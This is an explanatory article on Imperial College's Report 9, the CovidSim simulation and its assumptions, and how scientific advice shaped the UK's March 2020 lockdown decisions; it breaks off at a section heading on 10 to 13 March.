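# Imperial College's Report 9 and the UK Lockdowns of 2020: Epidemic Models, Government Decisions and the Press

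## The outbreak, the advisers and the decisions of March 2020

On 16 March 2020, epidemiologists at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, usually called Report 9. A non-pharmaceutical intervention is any measure against a disease other than a drug or a vaccine, such as isolating the sick or closing schools. The team, led by the mathematical epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, used a computer simulation of an epidemic to estimate how many people might die, and how many hospital beds patients would need, under different combinations of these measures. Some of the simulated death tolls were in the hundreds of thousands.

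On the day the paper came out, the prime minister, Boris Johnson, asked everyone in the UK to stop non-essential contact with others. A week later he ordered them to stay at home. Newspapers credited the Imperial team with the change of policy, and people have argued ever since about whether that was true and whether the simulation deserved the influence attributed to it.

By mid-March 2020, the disease had been publicly known for about eleven weeks. Chinese authorities reported an outbreak of pneumonia in Wuhan to the World Health Organization on 31 December 2019, and the organisation declared an international emergency on 30 January. The UK government's *Coronavirus action plan* (2020), published on 3 March, said that everyone seemed to be susceptible and that there was no vaccine or proven antiviral drug.

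### The arithmetic of an epidemic

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. Its value at the very start, when nobody is immune and nobody has taken precautions, has its own symbol, R0. If R is 2, then 100 infected people pass the virus to 200, who pass it to 400. If R is 0.8, the 100 infect 80, who infect 64, and the outbreak shrinks. Everything turns on whether R is above or below 1. Ferguson (2023), in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, spells out what this means for policy: with an R0 of 2, measures must block half of all transmission to bring R down to 1, and with an R0 of 4 they must block three quarters. (In general the share is 1 − 1/R0.)

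R does not measure how many people are currently infected, so an R of 1.5 is compatible with a dozen new cases a day or with fifty thousand. Estimates of R are also always out of date, because most people who test positive caught the virus a week or more earlier. The official weekly estimates that the government later released reflected transmission two to three weeks in the past.

R also does not measure how long each round of infection takes, so epidemiologists describe the speed of an epidemic by its doubling time, the number of days in which infections double. The UK had reported 590 cases and ten deaths by 12 March 2020. If cases had then doubled every five days, they would have reached about 11,000 in three weeks, compared with about 75,000 if they had doubled every three days. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, told the official UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that people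 at the time could not really picture how quickly such growth would turn small numbers into very large ones. He added that the true figures on 12 March were higher than the reported ones.

The infection fatality ratio, or IFR, is the share of all infected people who die. An IFR of 1% means 10,000 deaths per million infections, while an IFR of 0.01%, roughly Ferguson's final figure for the 2009 swine flu, means 100. The IFR is easy to confuse with the case fatality ratio, which in the action plan meant the share of people with symptoms who died. If 1,000 people catch a virus, 600 fall ill and six die, the case fatality ratio is 1% and the IFR is 0.6%. Early in an epidemic, the IFR is the harder of the two to estimate because people who never feel ill rarely get tested.

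Mitigation aims to slow an epidemic and suppression aims to reverse its growth, but a government can use the same kinds of measure for both. If 1,000 people are infected and R0 is 2, the virus will infect 8,000 people in the third round of transmission if nothing is done. Under mitigation, measures that block a quarter of transmission bring R down to 1.5, and the third round is about 3,400. The epidemic still grows, but more slowly and to a lower peak, and infections start to fall only when enough people have become immune (a third of the population in this simple example). Under suppression, measures that block 60% of transmission bring R down to 0.8, and the third round is about 500. Most people remain without immunity, however, so infections can rise again as soon as the measures stop. A government that chooses suppression needs either to keep the measures going, on and off, until a vaccine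 arrives or to find another way to hold R below 1.

The government and the modellers used "mitigate" differently. In the action plan, it meant a last phase in which the health service would care for the sick and keep essential services running. Modellers use it to mean slowing the spread and lowering the peak, which was closer to the phase the government called "delay".

Ferguson sorts the available measures into border controls, measures aimed at the sick and their contacts, and measures that reduce contact across the whole community. The argument for community-wide measures is that nobody can find every infected person fast enough. Almost none of these measures had been tested in a randomised trial, so estimates of their effect came from observational evidence, such as death rates in American cities that closed schools, bars and churches at different times during the 1918 influenza pandemic.

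### Who advised whom

The UK relied unusually heavily on universities for its epidemic modelling. Denmark, the Netherlands and Australia brought modellers into government, whereas UK academics worked from outside it, according to *Chapter 5*, the modelling chapter of the UK government's technical account of the pandemic. The two largest contributors were Imperial and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, with smaller groups at Warwick, Edinburgh, Bristol, Oxford and elsewhere.

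Their results went first to SPI-M-O, a committee of modellers who compared the groups' findings and agreed a common position. Graham Medley of the London School chaired it from January 2020, and Angela McLean, an Oxford professor of mathematical biology, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that she became co-chair on 27 March, after the first lockdown had begun. A separate committee, SPI-B, advised on how people would behave. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the Inquiry's report on decision-making, quotes Medley describing the links between the two committees as "non-existent initially".

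Both reported to SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies. SAGE has no permanent members. The government's chief scientific adviser convenes it for a particular crisis and invites the experts who seem to be needed. Patrick Vallance, who held that post, called the first Covid-19 meeting for 22 January 2020 and co-chaired every meeting with Whitty. By February 2022 SAGE had met 105 times, and more than 350 scientists had contributed to its work. Officials from government departments attended as observers and could ask questions or clarify points, but did not join the debate. SAGE did not make policy. Its formal output was minutes that gave ministers one agreed statement of the science and noted uncertainty where the co-chairs thought it mattered.

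Ministers made the decisions, and SAGE's advice was supposed to reach them through COBR, the emergency committee in which ministers and officials manage a national crisis. In practice, Vallance and Whitty delivered much of it in person. Vallance told the Inquiry that between March and May 2020 scientific advice went straight into regular meetings at 10 Downing Street, but that its route into the new ministerial groups set up alongside them was less clear.

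Almost none of this was public at the time. The custom had been to publish SAGE's papers only after an emergency was over, as the UK government acknowledged in its *Government response to Science and Technology Committee report*. That changed during the pandemic, and by 30 April 2021 the government had released 684 papers and sets of minutes. But on 16 March 2020, a journalist looking for the scientists' advice to ministers could download Report 9 from Imperial but could not read the minutes of SAGE, which had been advising the government for eight weeks. This partly explains why Report 9 came to stand for all of the advice.

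### Ferguson's group and the earlier outbreaks

Ferguson trained as a physicist and has been a professor at Imperial since 2001. In 2007 he founded a research centre there to analyse outbreaks. It started with about 50 people and had more than 150 staff and doctoral students by 2020. In a second *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023), he says the centre began work on the new virus on 13 January 2020. Five people produced its first estimate of the size of the Wuhan epidemic. By mid-March about 80 were contributing, and with Report 9 they began to call themselves the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team. Ferguson sat on SAGE, SPI-M-O and NERVTAG, a standing committee on new respiratory viruses that advised the health department. He states that he had no meetings or discussions with government ministers during the pandemic, though he and the team dealt directly with civil servants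 and health service officials in the first months.

By 2020, modelling had been used in British crises for two decades. When foot-and-mouth disease broke out among livestock in 2001, the agriculture ministry at first handled both the science and the response. About a month into the outbreak, the chief scientific adviser, David King, formed an emergency group of some fifteen people, for which Imperial, a joint Warwick, Cambridge and Edinburgh team and a government veterinary laboratory all built models. The models were central to the response, which included the slaughter of millions of animals. SAGE grew out of that group. The 2001 scientists had often discussed operational policy in detail, but SAGE had to keep to the science, a change that Ferguson thinks has caused strain ever since. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, SAGE and SPI-M-O first worked together in roughly the way they would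 in 2020. While ministers were ordering vaccines and antiviral drugs, modellers could say only that the IFR was at most about 0.1%, and reliable estimates took until August. The virus turned out to be very mild, with 457 British deaths according to the 2020 action plan, and critics later complained about the money spent.

Accounts differ on the effect of that mildness. According to BBC News' *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*, Hallett concluded in an earlier report that it "lulled" the country into a false sense of security. Ferguson had feared that it would, but he judges that outbreaks of Middle Eastern respiratory syndrome, Ebola and Zika kept the government's attention on the danger. In both accounts, British strategy still assumed an influenza pandemic that the authorities would mitigate with antiviral drugs, isolation of the sick at home and perhaps some temporary school closures.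 Ferguson cannot recall any discussion with British or American policymakers before 2020 of suppressing a pandemic for many months, except at the place where it first emerged. His own influenza simulations in the 2000s, which used the program that his team later adapted for Report 9, did not test prolonged suppression either. When the UK turned to suppression in March 2020, it had no existing plan for it.

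### The public measures

The government took six steps within three weeks in March, ending with the first lockdown. Four of them came in the last eight days. The second English lockdown followed in November.

| Date (2020) | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 3 March | The government publishes its action plan, with four phases: contain, delay, research and mitigate. |
| 12 March | The government moves from "contain" to "delay" and asks anyone with a new continuous cough or a fever to stay at home for seven days. |
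| 16 March | Johnson asks everyone to avoid non-essential contact and travel, to work from home if they can and to keep away from pubs and theatres. If one person has symptoms, the whole household should stay in for 14 days. |
| 18 March | Ministers announce that schools will close at the end of the week, except to vulnerable children and the children of key workers. |
| 20 March | Johnson tells pubs, restaurants, gyms, theatres and similar places to close that night. |
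| 23 March | Johnson orders people to stay at home except for a few purposes, such as buying food, daily exercise, medical need and work that they cannot do at home. |
| 5 November | A second national lockdown begins in England. It lasts until 2 December, and schools stay open. |

In British debate, "lockdown" usually means the order of 23 March and excludes the measures of the preceding week. The request of 16 March was advice that people could legally ignore, and the regulations that let the police enforce the stay-at-home order in England came into force only on 26 March. The answer to whether a scientific paper "caused the lockdown" therefore depends a good deal on which is meant, the voluntary measures of 16 March or the compulsory order a week later.

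The first lockdown covered the whole UK, but health is devolved, so Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland could set their own rules afterwards, and by the autumn they had done so. England lifted most of its restrictions on 4 July, Northern Ireland brought in a four-week "circuit breaker" on 16 October, and Wales brought in a two-week "firebreak" on 23 October.

### The UK Covid-19 Inquiry

Much of what is known about these weeks comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a statutory public inquiry chaired by a retired judge, Heather Hallett. Johnson set its terms of reference while still prime minister. The inquiry began in June 2022 and split its work into ten modules, each with its own hearings. It obtained witness statements, emails and minutes that had never been public. Module 2 dealt with decision-making at the centre of government, and Hallett published her report on it on 20 November 2025.

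The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* describes the response of all four UK governments as "too little, too late". Hallett rejected the criticism that the lockdown of 23 March was wrong, because by then ministers had clear advice that the health service would not otherwise cope and had left themselves no better choice. She also found that earlier action might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary, and that imposing it a week sooner would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England up to 1 July 2020. That estimate comes from a model, so readers who distrust all epidemic modelling have little reason to accept it. The findings about who knew what, and when, do not depend on the estimate because they rest on documents and testimony.

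## Scenario, forecast and worst case: what Report 9 calculated

Hallett's figure of 23,000 deaths and the death tolls in Report 9 are all estimates of what would happen under particular assumptions. Many readers took the report's tolls for forecasts, and much of the later argument comes from that.

### Three kinds of number

A forecast is an estimate of what will happen, such as how many new cases there will be each day next week. A scenario, also called a projection, is a calculation of what would happen under stated assumptions, for example that schools close next month and stay closed until July. Ferguson draws this distinction in his evidence to the inquiry and notes that modellers seldom forecast an epidemic more than a few weeks ahead. Like the weather, epidemics are hard to forecast further ahead, with the added difficulty that people and governments react to them.

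Anyone can check a forecast once its date arrives, but a scenario is harder to check because governments almost never do exactly what the modeller assumed. Nobody can observe a Britain that did nothing in 2020. Later data can still confirm or refute the assumptions behind the calculation, such as the infection fatality rate, so the complaint that a modeller who deals in scenarios can never be wrong is only half right.

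A reasonable worst case is a scenario that officials choose for planning because it is severe but still plausible. NHS leaders, health officials and modellers from three universities settled much of the Covid-19 scenario at a three-hour meeting at Imperial on 1 March 2020. They assumed that 1% of infected people would die, a rate SAGE had already accepted in principle, and that 8% would need a hospital bed. A planning table that the UK COVID-19 Inquiry (2024) has since published gives a worst-case shortage of 780,000 beds in England alone, or 328,000 with two of the proposed measures in place.

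SAGE's minutes for 3 March recorded the view that the IFR would probably be lower than the worst case. Ferguson disagreed at the time because he regarded 1% as the likely value, and he thinks that calling it a worst case may have encouraged people in government to expect a milder epidemic. The planning table has 8.8% of infected people over 80 dying. In Report 9, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) used 9.3% for the same group as their central assumption. Planners and modellers could therefore use almost the same figure but disagree about how likely it was.

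All the headline figures in Report 9 were scenarios, not forecasts: about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything, about 250,000 under the best mitigation, and between 5,600 and 120,000 under different forms of suppression. The 510,000 was not a worst case either, since the same paper gives 550,000 for a slightly more infectious virus and excludes deaths caused by full hospitals.

Report 9's wording did not make it easy to see that the unmitigated epidemic was a scenario and not a forecast. The team wrote that in such an epidemic they "would predict approximately 510,000 deaths", although they had just described the absence of any response as unlikely. In the press release, Imperial College London's *COVID-19*, Ferguson offered "concrete estimates of the scale of the threat". On 12 June the government released SAGE's copy of the paper, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions*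 (2020), with a cover note that warned readers not to interpret the results as a forecast. The government's 16 March page for the same paper had no such warning.

### How CovidSim works

CovidSim is an individual-based model, which means it keeps a record for every simulated person. Simpler models, called compartmental models, only count how many people are susceptible, infectious or recovered, so they have to represent most measures as a general cut in contact. CovidSim includes households and schools, so its users can simulate household quarantine and school closures.

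The program first divides a map of Great Britain into one-kilometre squares and fills them with simulated people to match the real population density. It uses census data to set people's ages and the sizes of their households. It places schools and workplaces and assigns people to them using data on class sizes, staffing, workplace sizes and the length of commutes. Everyone has a household, and pupils, students and workers also have a school, university or workplace, which may be in a different square from their home.

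The program uses a spatial kernel, a formula that makes infection between two people less likely the farther apart they are, instead of simulating journeys. An appendix to *An agent-based modelling approach to investigate the impact of gender on tuberculosis* (2026), a study of tuberculosis in Uganda, describes this method.

The program then advances in short time steps, at each of which it calculates a force of infection for every susceptible person. This is the rate at which infectious people would infect them. Infectious people at home, school or work add to it, as do infectious strangers in the wider community, according to distance. The standard formula for converting such a rate into a probability is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the rate and t is the length of the step. At a rate of 0.2 a day, a person has about a 5% chance of catching the virus in six hours and an 18% chance in a whole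 day. The program then uses a random draw to decide whether the person is infected.

The team set the contact rates so that about a third of transmission happened in households, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third in the community, which agreed with surveys of whom people meet. They assumed twice as many contacts per person in schools as elsewhere, to reproduce the infection rates among children in past influenza pandemics.

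In the model, people who develop symptoms do so 5.1 days after infection on average and become infectious 12 hours before that. People who never develop symptoms become infectious after 4.6 days, and those with symptoms are 50% more infectious than those without. The average gap between one infection and the infections it causes is 6.5 days. Infectiousness also varies widely between individuals, as it does in reality. Under the distribution the team chose, more than four people in ten have less than a tenth of the average infectiousness, and a small minority cause most of the spread. Everyone who recovers is immune for the rest of the simulation.

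Because chance decides each infection, two runs with the same inputs but different random numbers produce different epidemics. An early case might infect nobody in one run and ten people in another, so modellers run such a program several times and average the results. Chance matters most when cases are few. Once millions of people are infected, chance largely averages out, and most of the uncertainty in a national total comes from the inputs. Readers could not see much of that uncertainty, because the results tables give one rounded number for each combination of assumptions, with no range.

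### The inputs

The team used an R0 of 2.4 in the central case and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6, based on the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan. They started the British epidemic with a small number of infections from early January, doubling every five days, and adjusted that number until the simulation reproduced the 20 deaths reported by 14 March.

Report 9 used an infection fatality ratio (IFR) of 0.9%, with a 95% range of 0.4% to 1.4%. Ferguson traces the figure to twelve flights that took foreigners home from Wuhan between 29 January and 8 February. The receiving countries tested every passenger, ill or not. The results suggested that about 1% of the city had the virus at the peak, which meant the Chinese authorities were detecting only one infection in 19. About 18% of detected cases were dying, and dividing 18% by 19 gives a little under 1%. The team refined this to 0.7% for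 China, then raised it to 0.9% for Britain, whose population is older.

The paper's IFR rose steeply with age, from 0.002% for children under ten to 0.03% for people in their twenties, 0.6% for those in their fifties, 2.2% in their sixties, 5.1% in their seventies and 9.3% from 80 upwards. In the model, 4.4% of infected people needed a hospital bed, and 30% of those, or about 1.3% of all infected people, needed critical care. Half of the critical care patients, or 0.66% of all infected people, died. The team then set the death rate among the other hospital patients so that the overall IFR came to 0.9%. Patients who needed critical care stayed in hospital for 16 days, ten of them in an intensive care unit (ICU), and other patients stayed for eight.

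The five measures had the following assumed effects.

| Measure | Assumed effect | Assumed compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Case isolation | People with symptoms stay at home for 7 days and cut contacts outside the household by 75% | 70% |
| Household quarantine | Everyone in the household stays at home for 14 days; contacts at home double, contacts in the community fall by 75% | 50% of households |
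| Distancing of over-70s | Workplace contacts fall by 50% and other outside contacts by 75%; contacts at home rise by 25% | 75% |
| Distancing of everyone | Contacts outside home, school and work fall by 75% and workplace contacts by 25%; contacts at home rise by 25% | No separate figure: the cuts are averages for all households |
| Closing schools and universities | All schools and three quarters of universities close; contacts at home rise by 50% for students' families, and community contacts rise by 25% | Complete |

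The table includes increases because people who cannot meet in one place meet more in another. Most of the percentages were informed guesses. When the team modelled much the same measures for SAGE on 25 February, they warned that they had no reliable estimates of the effects of any measure except school closure, even for influenza.

A rough calculation shows why the team did not expect any single measure to be enough. Suppose that households and the community each account for a third of transmission, and schools and workplaces for a sixth each. Social distancing by everyone raises household transmission by 25%, leaves school transmission unchanged, and cuts workplace transmission by 25% and community transmission by 75%. About 79% of the original transmission remains, which lowers an R0 of 2.4 only to about 1.9. The team's model was more complicated but led to the same conclusion. In the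 model, bringing R to about 1 or below required general distancing, case isolation and either household quarantine or school closures.

### Deaths and intensive care beds

Report 9 calculated that if neither the government nor the public responded to the virus, 81% of people in Great Britain would catch it and daily deaths would peak after about three months. Critical care beds would be full by the second week of April. At the peak, patients would need 180,000 beds, while the team assumed that Great Britain had about 5,000, including those that hospitals could improvise in a surge. Total deaths would reach 410,000 with an R0 of 2.0, 510,000 with 2.4 and 550,000 with 2.6.

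Under mitigation, the measures last three months, or four for the over-70s. The best combination was case isolation, household quarantine and distancing of the over-70s, which halved the deaths to about 258,000 and cut the peak demand for ICU beds by two thirds, to 60,000. That is still twelve times the capacity. (The paper's text puts the excess at "at least 8-fold", on a more optimistic assumption about how many patients would need intensive care.)

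In the mitigation tables, stronger measures sometimes lead to more deaths. Adding school closure to the best combination lowers peak bed demand but raises deaths from 258,000 to about 360,000. General distancing combined with isolation and quarantine leads to 415,000 to 443,000 deaths, more than isolation and quarantine alone. This happens because the epidemic rebounds when strong measures end while most people are still not immune. Mitigation works by letting the virus spread among people who are unlikely to die from it, so a measure that prevents too much of that spread can increase total deaths.

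For suppression, the team therefore modelled measures that switch on and off for two years. With a trigger of 100, for example, general distancing and school closures start whenever hospitals admit more than 100 new Covid-19 patients to intensive care in a week, and stop when the weekly number falls to 25. Case isolation and household quarantine, where the package includes them, continue throughout. The team tried triggers from 60 to 400 admissions a week, which gives the ranges below.

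| Scenario for Great Britain, R0 = 2.4 | Deaths | Peak ICU beds needed | Multiple of 5,000 beds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No action | 510,000 | 180,000 | 36 |
| Best mitigation | 258,000 | 60,000 | 12 |
| Suppression: isolation, quarantine, general distancing | 85,000–98,000 | 9,700–11,000 | About 2 |
| Suppression: isolation, general distancing, school closure | 12,000–53,000 | 1,200–5,700 | 0.2–1.1 |
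| Suppression: all four measures | 8,700–39,000 | 1,200–4,900 | 0.2–1.0 |

Across all values of R0, the full package gave between 5,600 and 48,000 deaths over the two years, and the weakest package gave up to 120,000. Acting earlier greatly reduced deaths. With all four measures and an R0 of 2.4, a trigger of 60 led to 8,700 deaths and a trigger of 400 to 39,000. However, distancing stayed in force for 71% to 78% of the two years.

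None of these scenarios matched the lockdown of 23 March. In the full package, most people still went to work and workplace contacts fell by only a quarter. Report 9 describes the package as short of a complete lockdown, and Ferguson considers it closer to what Johnson announced between 16 and 20 March.

### The half-million by hand

The no-action figure does not need a simulation. Deaths are the population multiplied by the share who catch the virus and by the IFR. Great Britain had about 65 million people:

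65,000,000 × 0.81 × 0.009 ≈ 474,000

CovidSim's total of 510,000 deaths is about 8% higher than an average IFR of 0.9% would give. Rounding explains some of the gap, since 0.9% could stand for anything from 0.85% to 0.95%, which would give about 448,000 to 500,000 deaths. Age probably explains most of the rest. The program gives each simulated person the risk for their age group, so the total depends on how many of the infected are old. If the virus spread evenly through all ages, the rates in the paper would average about 1.2% for Britain's population. An average of 0.9% therefore implies that older people catch it less often than younger ones, and a small shift in that balance changes the total by tens of thousands. An average of 0.97% would produce 510,000 deaths.

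The 81% can be compared with a simpler calculation. If everyone mixes at random, the share z who eventually catch the virus satisfies z = 1 − e^(−R0 × z), which gives 88% for an R0 of 2.4. (New infections start to fall once 58% are immune, but by then so many people are infectious that the epidemic continues well past that point.) One would expect a lower figure from CovidSim because people in it repeatedly meet the same relatives and colleagues, so the virus runs out of new people to infect in one place while it is still spreading in another.

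Ferguson does the same calculation for the whole UK. He says every model that SPI-M-O used would have put the share infected above 80% for an R0 of 2.5 or more, so an IFR of 0.9% to 1% means about 500,000 deaths, and an IFR of 0.1% would have meant 50,000. The London School's paper, *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases, deaths, and demand for hospital*, estimated 350,000 deaths, although it had more people infected (85%), because its IFR was lower, at 0.63%. The half-million figure therefore depended mostly on how deadly the virus was assumed to be. CovidSim's complexity mattered for the other rows of the table, which estimated the effects of measures such as closing schools or quarantining households.

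### From 500,000 to 20,000

On 25 March, two days after the stay-at-home order, Ferguson answered MPs' questions by video. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published the hearing as *UK science, research and technology capability and influence in global disease outbreaks* (2020). According to Johns's Imperial news item, *J-IDEA's Neil Ferguson tells MPs lockdown can help NHS manage coronavirus*, he told them that demand for intensive care should peak in two to three weeks and then decline if the measures worked as expected. He also said that deaths would probably not exceed 20,000 and could be substantially lower.

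The next day an American website, the Daily Wire, ran the headline "Epidemiologist Behind Highly-Cited Coronavirus Model Drastically Revises Model". Its article, which relied on a *New Scientist* report by David Adam, said that Ferguson had drastically lowered his estimates after a single day of lockdown, having found that far more people had the virus than his team had thought. Adam told the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction (2020) that the Daily Wire's claims were "dangerous nonsense". Ferguson replied that he had been describing deaths with the new measures in place, and that without them his team still expected up to about 500,000 deaths. Their estimate of how deadly the virus was had not changed.

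The arithmetic supports Ferguson. With an IFR of 0.9%, 20,000 deaths mean about 2.2 million infections, or 3.4% of the population of Great Britain, compared with 81% if nobody acts. The two death totals differ because the measures prevent infections. The Independent reported from the same hearing that Ferguson expected the share of people infected in London, the worst-affected city, to level off at 5% to 10%. If 20,000 had been the new no-action figure, he would have had to cut the IFR to about 0.04%, less than a twentieth of the value in Report 9.

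Even writers who understood this sometimes mislabelled the figures. Reason (2020), an American magazine, explained correctly that Ferguson had not reduced his estimate, but called the half-million his "worst-case projection". *Scaling COVID-19 against inequalities*, a study of health inequality, described 20,000 as the team's "best estimate" for an epidemic under full controls. Report 9 names no best estimate for suppression. At the central R0, its death totals for the full package include 13,000 for a trigger of 100 and 24,000 for a trigger of 200, and Ferguson's 20,000 lies between them.

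A real revision changes the number even when the measures stay the same. That would happen if the team had found an error in the program or altered an input. Halving the IFR, for example, would halve every death toll in the paper. The team had made one such revision in mid-March, when reports from Italy and from British hospitals led them to double the share of hospital patients needing intensive care, from 15% to 30%.

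The Imperial College COVID-19 response team made another change on 25 March, the day of the hearing, in the opposite direction from the one in the headlines. Its *Planning scenarios for the next 6 months* (2020) raised R0 from 2.4 to 2.8, with 3.2 as an alternative, because British deaths and ICU cases were growing faster than the team had assumed. This would hardly affect the no-action total, since the random-mixing formula gives 93% infected instead of 88%. But it made suppression harder, because the share of transmission that measures had to block rose from 58% to 64%, or to 69% if R0 was 3.2.

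Unlike the figures in Report 9, Ferguson's figure of 20,000 deaths was very nearly a forecast, because by 25 March the government had adopted the measures he was assuming. It is therefore fair to judge him on that figure, but not on the 510,000. The 20,000 was too low. The UK had recorded about 40,800 deaths by July, and in June he told MPs that his team had underestimated how far into the epidemic the country already was, as Science Business' *Report on March 12 warned of up to 250,000 deaths* (2020) reported. By 22 March, more than 400 patients a week were entering intensive care, which was already above the highest trigger in the tables.

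## Influence: did Report 9 cause the lockdown?

People who say that Report 9 caused the lockdown usually mean that government policy changed on 16 March, that ministers learned something new from the paper, and that the change would otherwise have come later or not at all. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry collected enough emails, drafts and minutes to check all three claims against the dates.

### February: suppression on the table

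Until the end of February, the government's scientific committees discussed social restrictions only as a way to delay and flatten the epidemic. SAGE first considered community-wide measures for the UK on 13 February, when its papers covered school and university closures, mass gatherings and masks. Ferguson recalls doubting at first that even China's restrictions would push R below 1. Chinese case numbers changed his mind by the third week of February, and northern Italy's stay-at-home order persuaded him that the UK could do the same.

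He did not recommend it. On 21 February he emailed Whitty, Vallance and several others to say that the UK needed a strategy for the first signs of local spread, or it might be "bounced" into copying Italy, which he then thought would be unsustainable and certainly very expensive. He wanted planned mitigation instead. Whitty did not agree that local spread was inevitable and thought it too early to talk about ending containment.

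Four days later, Ferguson's team gave SAGE a paper based on CovidSim, covering much the same measures as Report 9 later would. They wrote that aggressive measures might bring R below 1 while they lasted, but that "too effective" measures would only postpone the epidemic until they ended. Whitty immediately responded that a postponed epidemic might arrive in the autumn or winter, when other respiratory infections already fill hospitals. For the next two weeks SAGE therefore asked the modellers for ways to flatten the curve without causing a second peak.

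Three weeks before Report 9, SAGE had simulations of something close to suppression from the same program, and its members took them as an argument against the strongest measures. The February paper counted only symptomatic cases, because the team had not yet finished its estimates of deaths and hospital demand. Ferguson believes that SAGE's members understood roughly how many deaths those cases implied. The program's output cannot have settled the policy by itself, since the advisers had drawn the opposite conclusion from similar output in February.

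Steven Riley, another Imperial epidemiologist, who sat on SPI-M-O but not on SAGE, faults the questions that officials asked the modellers. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 17 October 2023* (2023), he says they asked about school closures, delaying the peak and the reasonable worst case, but not whether restrictions could hold R below 1 for a long time. He thinks the government should have actively considered a national lockdown from 23 January, when the Chinese authorities closed off Wuhan, even if it had then decided against one.

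### 2 to 5 March: the half-million in the planning papers

The death toll that made Report 9 famous was in government papers two weeks before the report came out. Eastern Eye's *Johnson listened to his scientists but they were slow*, a reprint of a Reuters investigation, reports that on 2 March the modelling committee warned of more than 500,000 deaths. According to BBC News' *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told*, the committee's chair, Graham Medley, testified that it was already clear in February that the epidemic would overwhelm the health service, and that civil servants would have known of the concern.

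Imperial's paper of 2 March, *Summary indicative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 transmission* (2020), went to SAGE the next day in response to a government request. SAGE considered it alongside a separate analysis by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. This was the first meeting with modellers' estimates of deaths and hospital demand under different measures, based on the planning assumptions agreed on 1 March. Ferguson says the two groups reached similar conclusions. According to a summary paper for the same meeting, demand for beds in the reasonable worst case would "still greatly exceed supply" whatever the measures achieved.

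On 5 March SAGE discussed when to act. Imperial's paper, *Timing & local triggering of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality* (2020), was one of three on the question from the modelling committee. The team tested whether each local authority should start measures when demand on its own hospitals reached a certain level. Some of the packages they tested were strong enough to suppress the first wave.

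The advisers' view of when to act depended largely on their goal. A government trying to mitigate an epidemic should wait until perhaps a month before the peak, because measures that start too early only delay infections until the measures end, whereas one trying to suppress it should start at once. Ferguson says that SAGE assumed mitigation in all its discussion of timing before 13 March. Advice to wait was therefore reasonable for mitigation but bad for suppression, the goal the government adopted ten days later.

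By 5 March, officials had the half-million figure, two university groups' estimates of the effects of mitigation, and a written warning that hospitals would not cope. The papers described a reasonable worst case, and Ferguson thinks policy officials treated it as unlikely to happen.

### Riley's paper

Riley, not Ferguson, wrote the first Imperial document that called for suppression. On 1 March he sent colleagues a draft titled "The potential benefits of ongoing containment"; "ongoing containment" was his term for suppression. He compared 464,000 deaths in a rapid epidemic with 148 if the government suppressed the virus immediately. The second number looked strange even to him. But a World Health Organization mission had just reported that China intended to restart its economy while keeping the virus under control, and he thought British planners had to consider that possibility.

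Ferguson replied that "everyone in policy circles" knew that R could be brought below 1, but that there was no appetite for the draconian measures it would take. He added that Imperial was driving the UK's preparations, had the government's trust, and voiced its disagreements privately. Around 7 and 8 March he told Riley that he did not want the paper to become an official report of the response team, and suggested submitting it to a scientific journal instead. Riley had wanted it on Imperial's website. If Ferguson had agreed, Imperial might have published the case for suppression a week before Report 9.

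On 9 March, Riley heard on the radio that ministers would discuss social distancing that day. He emailed Medley and the modelling committee's secretariat to say that the government should close schools, have people work from home and take every other distancing measure it could for three weeks, because carrying on as usual would probably cause the "(at least partial) collapse of our health service". Medley answered that the choice was now "Full or Partial", and that the full option would save lives but do enormous harm to health and the economy. Riley replied that people kept implying mitigation was cheaper, but he had seen no economic analysis. At six the next morning he asked Jeremy Farrar, the director of the Wellcome Trust and a member of SAGE, whether he should send his paper to the whole committee. He slept for a couple of hours, then sent it without waiting for an answer.

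In the version he prepared for the committee, Riley (2020) used a simple compartmental model without age groups, geography or households. Mitigation was attractive because the epidemic would be over in a few months, once enough people were immune. Riley's main argument was that this would fail when intensive care filled up, because people who knew they could not get a ventilator would see fewer others, whatever the government said. If mitigation had already lowered R to 1.3, they would need to cut transmission by only 23% to bring it to 1. The epidemic would then continue at a steady level for the full 18 months that he modelled, and the population would still not have enough immunity to stop it.

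| Riley's scenario (66 million people, 18 months, R0 = 2) | Infections | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 53.2 million | 2.65 million |
| Mitigation goes to plan | 34.9 million | 1.74 million |
| Mitigation fails when critical care is full | 9.2 million | 446,000 |
| Sustained suppression | 274,000 | 2,670 |

The death tolls for no intervention and for successful mitigation are much higher than Report 9's because Riley assumed that the IFR would rise from 1% to 5% when patients could not get critical care. In the table, failed mitigation kills fewer people than successful mitigation because frightened people avoid infection, but it kills about 170 times as many people as suppression and takes just as long. Riley concluded that the government should impose strict distancing for a fixed period and use the time to plan.

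Ferguson had discussed the idea with Riley several times and disagreed with parts of it. He thought the history of epidemics did not support the claim that spontaneous caution would prolong them by a year or more, and that a fivefold rise in the IFR was hard to defend in detail. Later events supported him on both points. Bulgaria, which had lifted most restrictions by the autumn of 2020, had a fast wave that killed 0.25% of its population in two months. Fatality rates rose where hospitals were under strain, but by less than Riley had assumed.

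Riley's conclusion did not depend on the details, though. He told the Inquiry that he had not thought a model was necessary to justify the switch. Riley, who worked at Imperial, had put the case against mitigation to the government's modelling committee on 10 March, before Report 9 was published, using a different and far simpler model.

### 10 to 13 March: from warning to alarm

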